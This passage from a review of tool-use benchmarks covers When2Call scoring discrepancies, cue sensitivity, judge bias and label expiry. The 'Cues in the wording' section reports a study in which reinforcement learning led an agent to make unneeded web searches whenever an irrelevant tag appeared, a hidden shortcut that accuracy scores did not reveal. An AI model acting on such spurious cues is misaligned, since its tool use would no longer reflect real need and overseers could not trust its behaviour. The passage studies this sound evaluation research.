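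In the other version, the model writes its own response and GPT-4-Turbo sorts it into one of the four types. Ross and colleagues compared the two versions using F1 averaged over the types. Their 8-billion-parameter model with preference training scored 52.4 on the multiple-choice version and 66.1 on the judged version. They concluded that multiple choice can underestimate models trained on When2Call's examples, because the wording of the prepared answers affects the result.

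When2Call's multiple-choice and judge-based F1 scores seem to be on different scales. The published response counts reproduce the multiple-choice F1 only if it is averaged over all four response types, including direct answers. A direct answer is never correct in When2Call, so the F1 for that type is always zero and the average can't exceed 75. The judge-based F1 can't include that zero, at least for the GPT-4 models. GPT-4-Turbo had an F1 of 64.6 with 64.3% accuracy, but at that accuracy its F1 could not have exceeded about 59 if the zero were included.

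The table recalculates the multiple-choice scores of the three 8-billion-parameter models without the empty type.

| Training | Multiple choice, as published | Multiple choice, without the empty type | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.9 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| When2Call examples added | 49.4 | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Preference training | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

If the judge-based scores in the last column also leave out the empty type, multiple choice gave these models higher scores than the judge did. The differences are 4 to 9 points, and the smallest could be chance because the judge scored only 300 questions. Both methods rank the three kinds of training in the same order, which is better evidence than any individual score. Ross's advice to use a judge model for models trained on the examples is still sensible, because free text is closer to ordinary use.

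The published F1 for Llama 3.1 70B is also wrong. The listed value, 37.8, is the highest among the existing open models, but it is the model's accuracy. Its F1, calculated from the counts with the same formula used for the other models, is 17.6, one of the lowest.

A native tool call, written in the syntax the model was trained to use, is closest to what developers rely on, but it depends on both the model's decision to use a tool and its ability to write a valid call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that telling models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. The models wrote that they would call a tool but almost never produced a call that the software could run. A score based on valid calls would record this as underuse, although the models had decided to use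 the tool.

Ross's and Cheng's teams reduce malformed tool calls by presenting tools in the syntax each model expects. Counting malformed calls separately from direct answers would show how many remain. Testing the same queries in two formats would show whether the ranking of models depends on the format.

### Cues in the wording

A model can match the labels by reacting to features of the text that are unrelated to whether it needs a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an agent to do this, using reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python. In one run, every factual question began with the tag "[WEB_INDEX_742]", which had no bearing on whether a search was necessary.

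They then gave the agent grade-school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched on 0.9% of the problems without the tag and 40.1% of those with it. The effect of a cue is simply

Δ = (call rate with the cue) − (call rate without it),

or 39.2 points here. An agent trained without the tag showed a difference of only 1.4 points. Accuracy was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a test of final answers would have missed the problem.

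Cues suggesting code in the mathematics training problems had little effect on the agent's use of Python. The agent had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at the mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. The cue's meaning also matters, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

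Real benchmarks don't contain tags like these, but the wording of their queries can contain subtler cues. In When2Call, people wrote the questions that need a tool call, while Mixtral wrote the ones the tool can't answer. Mixtral's instructions were to write a single sentence of at most 10 to 30 words, with specific numbers where possible. A model could learn to associate that style with refusing, especially if it trains on examples made the same way.

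Training a classifier on only the text of the requests is an easy way to check whether their topic predicts a benchmark's labels. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that a sentence encoder given only the user's request identified the labelled tool about as well as a method using the language model's activations. The experiment tested which tool to use rather than whether to use one, but it shows that the topic of a request can be enough to predict a label. If a simple classifier does well on a benchmark's need labels, a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model knows its own limits.

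Queries with misleading wording make a harder test. For instance, the invented query "What is the current through a 10-ohm resistor at 5 volts?" contains the word "current" but needs no live data. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses misleading queries to compare probes with classifiers based on words or sentence meaning. The probes became less accurate on these queries but still beat the text-based classifiers, so wording explains some of their results but not all.

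Yang and colleagues propose testing each question with and without a cue, as they did, to measure the shortcut directly. To remove the shortcut, they subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward during training for every call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. The tag then had no effect on searches, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall. However, this penalty trains the agent to follow GPT-5 Nano's judgement of which calls are necessary, including any mistakes.

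### When one model writes, labels and judges

Mixtral did all the sorting and writing for When2Call, including the wrong responses in the multiple-choice version, so its tendencies affect every part of the test. GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and one of the three models judged, and it came first. Ross and colleagues point out that the judge only has to sort responses into types, so its skill with tools doesn't matter. It could still classify its own phrasing more easily. A second judge from another developer would show whether this affects the ranking.

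KAware has more overlap between the models it tests and the models used to build and score it. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5, after using its attempts to decide which tasks to keep. They also tested GPT-4.1, which checked the tool labels, helped control the quality of the tasks and judged whether each model had completed them. They guard against bias with written criteria, several automatic checks and the human inspections.

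People checked the tool labels and the tasks but not GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether a model had succeeded, so their checks can't explain why completion rates on internal tasks fall into two separate groups. Having people grade a sample of responses from each tested model would show whether GPT-4.1 grades some models more leniently. Taking a vote over repeated runs of a single judge, as Treviño's team did with five runs of GPT-4o, reduces random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

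### Labels that expire

Some labels become wrong as models improve, as with MetaTool's long calculations. Li and colleagues expect later models to handle some of the tasks that KAware marks as external, through broader training, longer context windows and built-in handling of images, sound or video. They plan to keep updating the labels. Scores from different versions won't be directly comparable, so researchers need to report the version used with each published score.

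Questions about recent news, as in MeCa-RAG, expire faster. Regular updates solve this but make old and new scores harder to compare. Invented facts, as in When2Tool's hardest knowledge tasks, last longer, but they can't test whether a model can identify which real facts it has learned.

Running each new model with and without tools produces fresh labels, but borderline queries remain a problem. *$R^2$* (2026), a study of tools for examining images, runs each question five times with tools and five times without. The researchers label a question "tool-beneficial" if the model gets at least four right with tools and at most two without, provided it called a tool in at least three of the five runs. If the two scores are reversed, the question is "tool-harmful". Other labels cover questions the model nearly always gets right both ways and those it nearly always gets wrong both ways, and the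 remaining questions are labeled "ambiguous".

With the extra category, weak evidence doesn't have to produce a yes or no label, but chance can still produce a wrong one. Suppose a model always calls the tool when it is available, but has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each run with or without it. The rules would label such a question "ambiguous" about two thirds of the time, "tool-beneficial" 11% of the time and "tool-harmful" another 11%. For one group of questions, the researchers reduce this risk by repeating the procedure on five versions of each question, with the answer options in different orders, and taking the most common label. This requires 50 runs per question for each new model.
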